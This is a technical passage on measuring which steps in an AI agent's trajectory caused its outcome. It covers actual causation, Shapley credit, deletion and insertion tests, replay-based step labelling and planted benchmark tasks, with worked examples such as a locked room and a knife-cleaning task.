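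1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, possibly empty, keeping them at the values they actually had and changing X would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2. (This matters only when X combines several events.)

To apply this to the run with the preempted text search, let N = 1 if the agent searches by name, T = 1 if it searches the text, K = 1 if it learns the file's location, and P = 1 if it fixes the bug. To keep the equations simple, suppose that the agent always succeeds when it knows the location and never does otherwise:

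- T = 1 − N, because the agent searches the text only if it has not searched by name.
- K = max(N, T), because either search reveals the location.
- P = K.

In the actual run, N = 1, T = 0, K = 1 and P = 1. The name search and the fix both happened, which meets condition 1. If we set N to 0 and let the other variables respond, T becomes 1 while K and P stay at 1. The plain but-for test therefore finds no effect, and ordinary replay goes no further than this test.

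To test condition 2, we hold T at its actual value of 0 and set N to 0 again. This time K = 0 and P = 0, so the fix disappears. N is a single event, so it meets condition 3 automatically, and the name search is an actual cause of the fix. The text search fails condition 1 because it never happened.

The redundant run has a different equation, T = 1, because the agent always searches the text. Setting N to 0 leaves P at 1, and holding other facts at their actual values doesn't change that, since the text search actually ran. Setting only T to 0 also leaves P at 1, for the same reason. Only setting both to 0 prevents the fix, so the pair is the cause, and each search is what Halpern calls part of a cause. Earlier versions of the definition count each search as a cause because they let the tester suppose that the other search had not happened.

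Lewis thought that judgements about symmetrical cases like this aren't clear enough to test a theory, so it would be unfair to mark a judge down for how it splits credit between two redundant searches. Giving the pair no credit at all is worse, because the agent did need the location.

A log may not show whether a run is redundant or preemptive. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that the exact meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination" tend to remain elusive. Suppose both searches run, but the agent opens the file from the name search's result before reading the other. If the causal model has a variable for which result the agent used, the tester can hold "used the text result" at 0, and the name search becomes a cause by itself. Halpern treats the Suzy and Billy example the same way, holding fixed that Billy's rock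 didn't hit.

Halpern allows only actual values because the original definition counted too many events as causes. In an example from Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C hadn't. A tester can easily make the same mistake. Suppose an agent writes a repair script, never runs it, and fixes the bug by hand. If the tester blocks the manual fix and makes the agent run the script, writing the script will look essential even though it didn't contribute to the actual fix.

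The equations are deterministic, and any randomness is part of the background conditions. The definition therefore applies to a single run with its randomness held fixed, as Mahale's version of replay does. If the randomness is redrawn, the tester compares success rates instead. While the text search stays blocked, replacing the name search lowers the success rate from 90% to 10%.

### The railway switch

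Holding facts fixed can also turn an irrelevant choice into a cause. In another of Hall's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived anyway, and the flip doesn't seem to be a cause of its arrival. Under Halpern's definition, it isn't one if the model has a single variable for which track the train takes. But if the model has separate variables for "train on the left track" and "train on the right track", holding the left-track variable at "no" and not flipping the switch puts the train on neither track. The train then never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause.

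An agent that chooses between two equally good search commands is in much the same position as the engineer. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual accounts fail here because their strategy for solving preemption and overdetermination gives the wrong result for switches.

Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model. They consider this an advantage because people can then argue about which model represents the situation better. Halpern adds that some imagined situations are too abnormal to count. For example, a situation where the train isn't on the left track although the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened, so it is poor evidence that flipping the switch was a cause.

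Normality is an unreliable guide for agents, though. If the policy always searches the text when it has not searched by name, a run with neither search is abnormal too, and the name search would no longer count as a cause. Contrastive accounts of causation, such as Jonathan Schaffer's, may help a tester more, because they define a cause relative to a stated alternative. Searching by name made the difference between success and failure compared with not searching at all, but it made no difference compared with searching the text. The tester can measure both effects by replaying the run without the name search, once with the text search blocked and once with it available.

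### When two steps must both go wrong

*Causal Agent Replay* includes a synthetic test of joint causes. The outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, much as data is lost only if an agent both fails to back up a database and deletes the wrong table. A third step is irrelevant. Judging from Jaineet Shah's figures, each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Both went wrong in the recorded run, so the failure was certain. Redrawing both leaves a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of failure, so the total effect of the pair is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

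The effect of one step depends on what happens to the other.

| The other step | Chance of failure if this step stays bad | Chance of failure if redrawn | Effect of this step | Sum for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays bad | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Redrawn | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Average of the two cases | | | 0.455 | 0.91 |

Neither 1.4 nor 0.42 matches the total of 0.91. Shah describes the two sums as about 2 and about 0, which is right only if a redrawn step almost never goes wrong.

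The average does match. If both steps are redrawn and the recorded bad actions are then put back one at a time, whichever goes back first raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, and the other raises it from 0.3 to 1. Each step therefore gets 0.21 when its action goes back first and 0.7 when it goes back second, for an average of 0.455. This average over all orders is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings among its members. Li and colleagues use it to redistribute rewards in training.

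*Causal Agent Replay* estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the irrelevant one. The estimates sum to 0.909, but the match with 0.91 is weak evidence that the tool works, because Shapley values add up to the total effect however they divide it. The even split and the near-zero third value are better evidence, at least for a three-step problem. Ten steps have 3.6 million possible orders, so the tool samples orders at random and pairs each one with its reverse.

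Replay that runs both the actual action and the alternative considers the steps only in the order they happened. In the test of the missing copy, the agent chooses again at the deletion step in both branches, so the missing copy gets a blame score of 0.21. In the test of the deletion, the copy is already missing, so the deletion gets 0.7. The scores add up to 0.91, but the deletion gets more than three times the blame of the missing copy, although the failure needed both equally. Shah's comparison with the recorded outcome would give the missing copy 0.91 and the deletion 0.7, a sum of 1.61.

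Averaging also helps with redundancy. Whichever redundant search is put back first raises the success rate from 10% to 90%, and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.4. But two unrelated steps that each add 0.4 would get the same scores, so the average alone doesn't show that the searches can substitute for each other. Averaging doesn't solve preemption either, because the text search isn't among the recorded steps. If the agent is free to run it, the name search still gets zero.

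### Removing groups and blocking backups

A tester can check a suspicious pair by measuring

I = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B),

where E is how much the chance of the recorded outcome falls when the tester replaces the steps in brackets and keeps the other recorded step. For the redundant searches, I = 0.8 − 0 − 0 = +0.8. For the lost table, I = 0.91 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.49. A positive value therefore points to steps that back each other up, a negative one to steps that act together, and a value near zero to steps whose effects simply add.

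Measuring an interaction takes four success rates instead of two, so it is noisier than measuring one step. With 16 continuations for each rate, the margin of error is about ±0.29 for the searches and ±0.35 for the lost table. Both interactions would probably be detectable, but one of 0.2 would not.

Testing every pair of steps in a 64-step trajectory would take about 33 GPU-hours, assuming 16 continuations for each of the 2,016 pairs and the 3.7 seconds per continuation of Haiyue Zhang's ALFWorld audit. Choosing groups by content makes more sense, for example all the steps whose replies contain the file's location. If replacing the whole group changes the outcome, the tester can split the group to see which steps can substitute for each other. If the outcome stays the same, the steps may have no effect, their effects may cancel, or there may be a backup outside the group.

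The continuations are the best place to look for such a backup. If the agent searches the text in fifteen of the sixteen runs without the name search, the tester has found the backup without extra runs. The tester then blocks the text search and replays again.

| Kind of step | Fall in success, backup available | Fall in success, backup blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, such as reading an irrelevant help page | 0 | 0 |
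| Replaceable, such as the name search | 0 | 0.8 |
| Needed, such as the only search that works | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A single-step test gives zero both for a step that does nothing and for a step that has a backup. It is better to call a step idle only if it still has no effect after the tester blocks the known backups, and to report which backups those were, because "replaceable by a text search" is more informative than a zero.

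The test needs a control in which the text search stays blocked but the agent keeps the name search. Success should remain at 90%. If it falls, the block itself is lowering success, perhaps because the agent needs the blocked tool later or wastes turns on error messages. This is one way an unrealistic edit can distort a result.

Freezing every later action at its recorded value would also stop the backup, but it gives the wrong answer for searches. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of freezing to separate an action's effect through the environment from its effect through later decisions. If the tester replaces the name search and then forces the recorded next action, the agent opens the right file by its path without having learned the path, and the fix succeeds. The search then seems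 to have no effect, because it affects the outcome only through the agent's later decisions. But the same method would correctly show that the key matters in the locked room, since unlocking the door fails without it.

The tester has some choice in what to block and could keep blocking things until almost any step had an effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies Halpern's definition to two explicit pools, one of suspected causes and one of facts that the tester may hold fixed. Publishing both pools before the replay would limit the tester's choices.

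### Credit for training and an account of what happened

Halpern and Pearl distinguish the prospective question of whether something could make a difference to an outcome from the retrospective question of whether it was the actual cause in a particular case. The relevant question for training is close to the prospective one. If the agent always does a text search when it has not searched by name, making the name search more likely won't raise its success rate. A training method can therefore rightly give the name search little or no credit, and if every search uses a turn, it may be right to discourage doing both.

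An account of a particular run has to answer the retrospective question of which steps actually caused the outcome. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives, and many juries consider A the actual cause of the damage, although B would have destroyed the house anyway. Similarly, suppose an agent posts a customer's password in a public channel, but would otherwise have posted it in its next message. Replaying the run without the first message gives that step a contribution of zero, because the password still gets out. It would be wrong to write in an incident report that the step had no effect, because that message exposed the password.

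Even for training, a credit of zero for a replaceable step is correct only while its backup remains in place. Both searches in the redundant run get zero, and a method that treated both as useless could train the agent to drop them together, which would cut its success rate from 90% to 10%. If the agent drops only the text search, the name search's contribution, compared with not searching, rises from 0 to 0.8. The trainer therefore has to measure the credits again as the policy changes.

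## Deleting or keeping the most credited steps

Measuring every step separately takes thousands of continuations. A test that uses fewer continuations ranks the steps by the credit a method gave them and checks whether the run needed the highest-ranked ones. Deletion removes steps from most to least credited and records how quickly success falls. Insertion starts with no steps and adds them back in the same order. Each test gives one score for the whole credit assignment.

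### The tests in image and text classification

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed this pair of tests in *RISE* (2018) to evaluate rankings of an image's pixels. The deletion test plots the classifier's probability for its original answer against the fraction of pixels blanked. Each test's score is the area under its curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27, which means roughly that 27% of the pixels must be blanked before the classifier stops labeling it an albatross.

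Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid grading explanations against boxes that people had drawn around objects. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a correct explanation would then score lower for highlighting the road. When they deleted pixels, they replaced them with a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

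DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used similar tests for text classifiers. If x is the text, r is its top-ranked words and p is the probability of the classifier's original answer, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency here measures a loss, so it should be low. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, and compared the results with those of random rankings.

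On film reviews, ranking words by the classifier's attention weights matched the words people had marked better than LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction (0.417 against 0.280, out of 1). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). On a set of sentence pairs, attention did slightly better than a random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487). A ranking that looks sensible to people can therefore do worse than chance on a test of what a model used, and the same may be true of rankings from model judges.

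### What it means to remove a step

For an agent, let S(K) be the chance of success when the tester keeps only the steps in the set K. If Tₖ is the k most credited of n steps, the measures become

- deletion curve: D(k) = S(all steps except Tₖ)
- insertion curve: I(k) = S(Tₖ)
- comprehensiveness: D(0) − D(k)
- sufficiency: I(k), the success that survives, or I(n) − I(k) if written as a loss
- area under the deletion curve: the sum of [D(k−1) + D(k)] / 2n for k from 1 to n, and likewise for insertion.

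Steps always go back in their original order in time, whatever their rank.

To use these formulas, the tester must specify what happens when a step is removed. Blanking one pixel leaves the others unchanged, but an agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones. In recorded-action replay, the environment executes the remaining recorded actions without running the model, and any action that has become impossible does nothing. The tester can instead let the agent choose again at each removed step and force the recorded action at each kept one. The agent can then make up for the removed step, much as the image classifier filled in a blurred patch.

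Forcing the agent to take the kept actions can create an unrealistic history. Letting the agent choose every action after the first removed step avoids this, but the tester then keeps no later steps, so the test becomes ordinary resampling.

### The curves for the locked room

In the locked-room run, the judge gives the most credit to step 3 (a second look at the key), followed by step 2 (taking the key), step 4 (unlocking the door) and step 1 (rereading the task). Under recorded-action replay, the run still succeeds when step 3 is deleted. When step 2 is deleted as well, the door can't be unlocked, so the run fails, and it still fails as the remaining steps are deleted. An ideal order would start with step 2 or step 4, so the first deletion would make the run fail.

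| Steps removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, judge's order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Deletion, ideal order | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Insertion, judge's order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Insertion, ideal order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

A shuffled control randomly reassigns the credit values among the steps of the same trajectory. Its area, averaged over all possible orders, is 0.292 in both tests, so the judge is worse than chance at deletion and better than chance at insertion.

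This happens because the run needs both the key and the door. The deletion curve depends only on how early the first needed step appears in the ranking, and the insertion curve only on how late the last one appears. The judge's ranking scores worse on deletion because it puts an idle step first, and better on insertion because it puts the other idle step last. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the same way. Removing the judge's top two steps eliminates all the success, which gives a perfect comprehensiveness score, but keeping only those two preserves none of it because the door is missing.

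Here are the areas for four orders, including the deletion area when the agent decides again at the removed steps.

| Order | Deletion, recorded actions | Insertion, recorded actions | Deletion, agent decides again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 4, 1 (judge) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.650 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.550 |

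The last order ranks the door below both idle steps and still gets a perfect deletion score under recorded-action replay, so testers should report insertion too. Recorded-action replay also doesn't show whether the key or the door deserves more credit, but letting the agent decide again does, because the agent gets the door right more often than the key. The areas in the column for letting the agent decide again are larger because an agent that chooses every action afresh still succeeds 40% of the time.

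These scores depend on the order of the credits but not on their size. A judge that gave the second look 0.31 and the key 0.30 would get the same areas as one that gave them 0.9 and 0.05, as long as both ranked all the steps in the same order.

### Labelling steps by replaying the rest

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use recorded-action replay to label single steps for training. Their procedure takes a successful run, in ALFWorld for example, and goes through it from the first step to the last:

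1. Remove the step, together with any steps already labelled redundant.
2. Replay the remaining recorded actions and note which later ones have become impossible. Wen and colleagues call these the dependent steps.
3. If the task still succeeds, label the step and its dependent steps redundant, and leave them out of every later test.
4. If the task fails, label the step necessary and put it back.

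In one run, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table.

| Step | Action | Label | Later steps that become impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes to drawer 1 | Redundant | 1 |
| 1 | Opens it and finds nothing | Redundant | None |
| 2 | Goes to drawer 2 | Redundant | 3 |
| 3 | Opens it and finds a spoon | Redundant | None |
| 4 | Goes to the countertop and sees a knife | Necessary | 5, 7, 9 |
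| 5 | Takes the knife | Necessary | 7, 9 |
| 6 | Goes to the sink | Necessary | 7 |
| 7 | Cleans the knife | Necessary | None |
| 8 | Goes to the side table | Necessary | 9 |
| 9 | Puts the knife on it | Necessary | None |

Four of the ten steps are redundant. Wen and colleagues don't report the share of redundant steps across all their runs, so this case can't show how common such steps are. The procedure has to check the final result as well as whether each action is possible, because without the cleaning in step 7, every other action still works but the agent delivers a dirty knife.

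The drawer searches are redundant only in hindsight. The agent didn't know where the knife was, and it learned from searching the drawers that it had to look elsewhere. That information doesn't affect a replay because the recorded actions take the agent to the countertop anyway.

Wen and colleagues recognise this problem for actions that only gather information, such as examining an object. Skipping them changes neither the environment nor the recorded actions, so replay can't test them, and the procedure labels them necessary by default. In the locked room, it would label the two idle steps, rereading the task and looking at the key a second time, as necessary. The default matters more in ScienceWorld, where agents often read instructions or take measurements.

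The order of testing matters too. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. The trip to the bathroom and back is pointless, but removing only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom, and the task fails. Testing from first to last avoids this problem because the procedure removes the trip to the bathroom before it tests the return, so it finds both redundant.

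The same rule chooses arbitrarily between two steps that can replace each other. If an agent washes the knife twice, the first wash counts as redundant and the second as necessary, but testing from last to first would swap the labels. The rule can also miss redundant steps. Suppose a lamp is off, each press of its switch toggles it, and the agent presses three times to turn it on. Removing any one press leaves the lamp off, so all three count as necessary, although one press would have been enough.

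Wen and colleagues acknowledge that failure after a step is removed doesn't prove the step was necessary. The procedure still labels the step necessary whenever the task fails, and they describe the labels as exact ground truth. That description fits the "redundant" label much better, because the replay completed the task without the step.

The procedure needs a successful run because it tests whether the run still succeeds after steps are removed. If a run failed because the agent never cleaned the knife, removing steps can't supply the missing action, so every shortened version fails too. Removing a harmful step might rescue a run that it spoiled, but that would be a different test. For failed runs, Wen and colleagues use a small model trained on the labels from successful ones. In ALFWorld, its predictions matched the replay labels for 95% of steps in successful runs. Failed runs had no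 replay labels, so they compared the predictions with the judgments of another model, GPT-5.2, which agreed with 85% of them.

Replaying recorded actions takes little compute. It needs no graphics processor, and one replay per step is enough where the environment is deterministic. But when a run has few redundant steps, even a poor judge can score well on a deletion test. If the labels for the knife run are right, an ideal order has a deletion area of 0.05 and a random order averages 0.107, which looks excellent unless the tester also reports the shuffled control. Insertion separates the two much better, with an area of 0.45 for the ideal order and an average of 0.107 for a random one.

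### Masking parts of written reasoning

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, apply deletion to solutions of GSM8K school mathematics problems. They replace one span of the reasoning, such as a calculation or sentence, with padding tokens of the same length and measure how much less probable the final answer becomes:

importance of s = log P(a | x, r) − log P(a | x, r with s masked),

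where x is the problem, r is the reasoning, s is the span and a is the answer the model gave. The model only has to score the existing answer again, not write a new continuation.

In one problem, a buffet has 36 dishes. Three contain mango salsa, one-sixth contain fresh mango and one contains mango jelly. Oliver avoids mango but can pick it out of two dishes. The calculation "1/6 × 36 = 6" had the highest importance (806), followed by the total number of mango dishes (646). The final subtraction, which gives the answer of 28 dishes he can eat, had the lowest (102). Khandoga and colleagues explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the mango count is known. Its score is probably also low because the next line repeats the answer, so masking the subtraction hides very little.

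The opening phrase about breaking the problem down step by step scored 387, the third highest of all, which doesn't fit their other claim, that the method clearly separates critical reasoning from scaffolding. A fall of 806 in the logarithm is also far too large for a two-digit answer, so only the relative sizes of the scores seem safe to interpret.

Across 13,737 spans, calculation chains were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important. Longer spans tended to score higher (correlation 0.56), possibly just because masking more text disrupts the model more. About 83% of the spans came from solutions with wrong answers, where masking had slightly larger effects than in solutions with correct answers. The method therefore measures how much a span supports the answer the model gave, whether or not that answer is right.

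Of the spans, 3.5% were distractors, meaning that masking them made the answer more probable. Khandoga and colleagues' counts show that distractors were more common in correct solutions (about 4.9% of spans) than in wrong ones (about 3.2%). This is evidence against their suggestion that verbose reasoning goes with failure, although they note that 76% of the distractors came from wrong solutions.

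Giving important spans more weight in training raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points over uniform credit, and reversing the weights lowered it. Khandoga and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scores capture causal structure. The result suggests that the scores are useful, but they did not test whether giving extra weight to every calculation, without any masking, would work as well. The method did not improve results on code, where a correct answer depends on many parts at once and their rules for finding spans mainly detect arithmetic.

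### Where deletion and resampling disagree

Deletion and resampling should give the same result for a step that neither changes the environment nor gives the agent new information, such as the second look at the key. They should also give similar results for an essential step that the agent would rarely choose again.

A step's effect under recorded-action replay differs from its contribution against a fresh draw when the agent would readily make up for losing the step. If a tester removes the walk to the sink from the knife run, the recorded actions never clean the knife, so the step's effect is 1. But an agent holding a knife it has to clean would almost certainly walk to the sink if it could choose again, so the step's contribution against a fresh draw is close to zero. In the locked room, recorded-action replay gives the key and the door an effect of 1 each, but their contributions are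 0.4 and 0.2.

Dependence between steps adds to this overstatement. Removing the walk to the countertop also disables taking, cleaning and delivering the knife, so that one removal measures the loss of four steps. Each of the six necessary steps has an effect of 1, so their effects add up to 6 for a single success. Masking has a similar problem. If the calculation of the six fresh-mango dishes is masked, the later total still uses the 6 without explanation. If the model were resampled from that point, it would probably redo the calculation. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that the model never saw padding in the middle of a text during its original training, and that resampling could give cleaner estimates but would take more computation.

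Deletion can also understate an effect, as it can for the drawer searches, whereas resampling lets a search affect the agent's later choices. Resampling also avoids labelling anything necessary. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* notes that its credit only compares an action with the available alternatives, so two equally useful searches get equal credit.

Resampling is noisier, though. In one ALFWorld run from Zhang's audit, the agent took the same cloth from the same place four times in a loop. Zhang measured the contributions of three of those steps as +0.33, −0.17 and +0.25, and describes these estimates as coarse and noisy. If such a run succeeded, replaying its recorded actions once, with one pass through the loop removed, could show whether it would still have succeeded.

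A judge that gives high credit to the walk to the sink will do well in a deletion test and badly in a resampling test, where the agent chooses again. The deletion test is the relevant one if the credit is meant to show which steps the finished sequence of actions required. Testing whether the credit identifies the choices that raised the agent's chance of success requires resampling.

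## Environments in which the important steps are known

Deletion and resampling can give the same step very different scores, and an ordinary task has no independent answer to check them against. When a judge disagrees with a replay, either could be wrong. In a planted task, the designer decides in advance which steps affect the outcome, so researchers can check which one is wrong.

Shah considers it essential to check any attribution method against known cases, because plausible answers that nobody has checked this way make these tools untrustworthy.

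### Building a task with a known answer

The locked room is an easy planted task. Key-to-door tasks, a standard family in reinforcement learning, are harder because they put a long distraction between the key and the door. In the usual version, the agent can pick up a key in the first room but gets no reward for it. It then spends a long time in a second room collecting apples for small rewards. In a third room, it finds a door that opens only with the key and gives the final reward. The designer knows that the final reward depends on picking up the key, not on anything in the second room.

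Each ingredient of a planted task exposes a different fault.

| Ingredient | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| One early action that decides the final reward | Spreading credit evenly |
| A long delay before that reward | Favouring the latest steps |
| Other rewards along the way | Crediting whatever the agent was doing when a reward arrived |
| Chance events | Crediting good luck |
| Inserted idle steps that look useful | Crediting appearances |

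The other rewards also add noise to the total. Suppose the second room lasts 20 steps, and at each step the agent has an even chance of getting an apple worth 0.5, whatever it does. The door always gives a reward of 1 to an agent with the key. The apples give the total reward a standard deviation of about 1.1, so someone who sees only total rewards needs about 20 runs with the key and 20 without for an 80% chance of detecting that the key matters. If the room lasts 200 steps, they need about 200 runs of each kind.

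Methods that pass credit backwards one step at a time learn slowly when rewards are long delayed. In temporal-difference learning, each update moves a state's predicted value towards the prediction for the next state. Li and colleagues show that in the simplest version, a reward at the end of 100 steps takes about 100 attempts to affect the prediction for the first state. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the number of updates needed to correct the remaining error grows exponentially with the delay.

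Inserted idle steps need the most care. In a grid world, the designer can add an action that the program ignores, and a scripted agent will carry on as before. But a language model reads its whole history, so even an irrelevant notice on the wall could change what it does later. The tester therefore has to replay the run with and without the inserted step to check whether it has an effect. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time in both cases, 200 continuations per branch show only that the effect is within about 8 percentage points of zero. Narrowing that to 2 points takes about 3,100 continuations per branch.

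The steps that have no effect should also look useful. A judge can easily ignore a "wait" command, but is more likely to credit a second look at the key or a confident summary of the plan. The pivotal step shouldn't be too obvious either, since a language model can credit picking up a key because its training data links keys to doors, whatever happens in the trajectory. The designer could make the door open only for an agent carrying a spoon, and leave a useless key nearby.

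A simple score is the share of credit, ignoring its sign, that falls on idle steps. This should be compared with the share under uniform credit, which is 99% if a task has one pivotal step and 99 idle ones. A method that puts 60% of its credit on idle steps in that task is far from faithful, but much better than uniform credit.

### Crediting the change in a prediction

RUDDER, the return-decomposition method introduced earlier, makes its predictions with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. If gₜ is the predicted return after step t, the step's credit is

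cₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁.

The credits add up to the last prediction minus the first. A constant error in the predictions cancels, so a network that always predicts 0.1 too high gives the same credits as a perfect one.

A network can predict the return well at the end of a run and still give the wrong credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call one such case the explaining-away problem. In the locked room, the final state shows whether the door is open, so the network can learn to predict the return from that state without using the key. Its prediction would stay at 0.4 until the last step and then jump to 1, so the door would get a credit of 0.6 and the key would get none. For the differences between successive predictions to be useful, the network has to predict the return as well as it can at every step.

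Even perfect predictions can give credit to a step that contributes nothing. Suppose an agent has to bring back a tool. It picks up the only crate in the store, which has an even chance of containing the tool, reads the label, and carries the crate home whatever the label says. The predicted chance of success is 0.5 until the agent reads the label. If the label lists the tool, the prediction rises to 1 and reading gets a credit of +0.5, which is all the credit given in that run. If not, the prediction falls to 0 and reading gets −0.5. But reading the label doesn't change what is in the crate or what the agent does with it, so it has no effect on the outcome.

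(The published formula attaches each credit to an action and the state before it. The jump therefore falls on the next action, carrying the crate home, instead of on reading the label.)

This does little harm to training, because the +0.5 and −0.5 average out over many runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that with an optimal redistribution, the average credits of the actions available in a state are all off by the same amount. As noted earlier, this shared error can change how steps rank without changing the expected update.

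Assigning luck to the step that reveals it can even make it easier to judge the agent's own choices. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of someone who repairs and sells watches and must decide whether a particular brand is worth repairing. Bad weather makes some deliveries expensive. If the average profit is 10 and the weather adds or subtracts 20, it takes about 16 sales to be confident that the average is above zero. A network that learns to recognise bad weather can assign its cost to the delivery, which makes it much easier to tell whether the repair is worthwhile.

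On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo methods, which average whole returns, and exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning, tree search and reward shaping (adding extra rewards to guide the agent). On Atari games, it improved the scores of PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, most clearly where rewards came late. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that even a poor redistribution of rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, so these improvements, like other training gains, are weak evidence that the credit matched what the steps caused.

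### Attention weights and hindsight

SECRET trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict whether the reward will be positive or negative. As Li and colleagues describe it, each step's credit is the reward multiplied by the attention weight on that step, which is roughly how much the network uses the step in its prediction. An informative step can get a large weight without affecting the outcome. In the crate example, the label is the best predictor of the outcome, so a well-trained network would probably give it most of the weight.

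Tan and colleagues adapted hindsight credit assignment for language models. The method divides the probability of an action given what happened later by its probability beforehand. If the later result is success or failure, the method handles the crate correctly. Agents read the label equally often in successful and failed runs, so the ratio is 1, which means neutral credit.

The version that uses the final state as the later result can miss real causes. If runs with different choices all end in states that look the same, the final state gives no information about the choice, so the ratio is 1 even for an action that determined the reward.

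### Replaying with shared randomness

Li and colleagues compute credit by simulation, in four stages:

1. Choose a random subset of the steps in a recorded trajectory.
2. Run the task again from the start. Draw a new action from a reference policy at each chosen step. At the other steps, repeat the recorded action if the run is still in the recorded state, and otherwise let the agent choose.
3. Reuse the recorded reward and next state whenever the state and action both match the record. Otherwise draw new ones.
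4. Subtract the new return from the recorded one.

The Shapley formula then averages these differences into a credit for each step. Suppose the state in the locked room is just the position of the key and the door, and the reference is the agent's own policy. In the successful run, the key step gets a credit of 0.45, the door step gets 0.15, and the two idle steps get zero. The contributions measured earlier were 0.4 for the key step, 0.2 for the door step and zero for the idle steps.

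The paper compares credit methods on five requirements. Three came up earlier: zero credit for non-causes, some credit for causes, and more credit for larger effects. The fourth is that if two actions have equal effects, the one the policy would have taken anyway gets less credit. The fifth is that the credits add up to the return minus what the reference policy would have achieved. In the locked room, the credits of 0.45 and 0.15 add up to 0.6, which is the return of 1 minus the reference policy's 0.4.

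Li and colleagues try to prove that their method gives every cause some credit, but the proof fails because positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose a lamp lights when two switches point the same way. The reference policy leaves both down, and the agent flips both up. Undoing either flip alone turns the lamp off, but undoing both leaves it on. Each flip therefore gets a credit of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, although each makes a difference while the other is in place.

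They grade the methods as follows.

| Requirement | RUDDER | SECRET | Hindsight credit assignment | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for non-causes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Some credit for causes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Less for what the policy would do anyway | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| More for larger effects | No | No | No | Yes |
| Correct total | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

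"Partly" includes methods that meet a requirement in principle but not in practice. Li and colleagues don't state what share of each method's credit fell on non-causal actions, and a method gets the same "no" whether that share is 1% or 50%. The last column describes exact values, but the training experiments estimated them from 1 or 16 replays per trajectory. That difference can matter, since quantile credit assignment, another method in the comparison, meets three requirements with exact values but only one when a network has to learn them.

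### Forks, luck, locks and doors

The grades refer to a task called the Fork, in which the agent makes 100 two-way choices and only the first affects the final reward. Every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The right first choice adds 1 to the final reward, or 0.37 after discounting for the delay. The noise gives the total return a standard deviation of about 66, so detecting this effect from total returns alone would take about half a million runs of each first choice.

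Li and colleagues trained agents on this task 1,000 times per method. Every agent trained with their credit method learned the right first choice, compared with about 5% of those trained with PPO and 58% of those trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The 58% is close to chance, because an agent that drifts at random between two choices will settle on the right one about half the time.

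The second task is a 100-step version of the coin-flip example from earlier. The agent's first action leads either to the luck branch, with the coin flip, or to a skill branch, where the last action decides the reward. Without added reward noise, several older methods matched or beat the new credit. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new credit did best, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. Hindsight credit assignment failed even without noise, because both branches end with the same observation.

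Li and colleagues also used a version of this task to compare the credits directly. They counted a method as correct only if it gave the first action more credit in a successful run on the skill branch than in one on the luck branch. But the agent in this comparison acts at random, so it succeeds half the time on either branch. The first action therefore contributes zero on both branches when measured against another action drawn from the policy. A method that estimated this contribution perfectly would fail this test, so designers of planted tasks have to state which kind of credit they built in.

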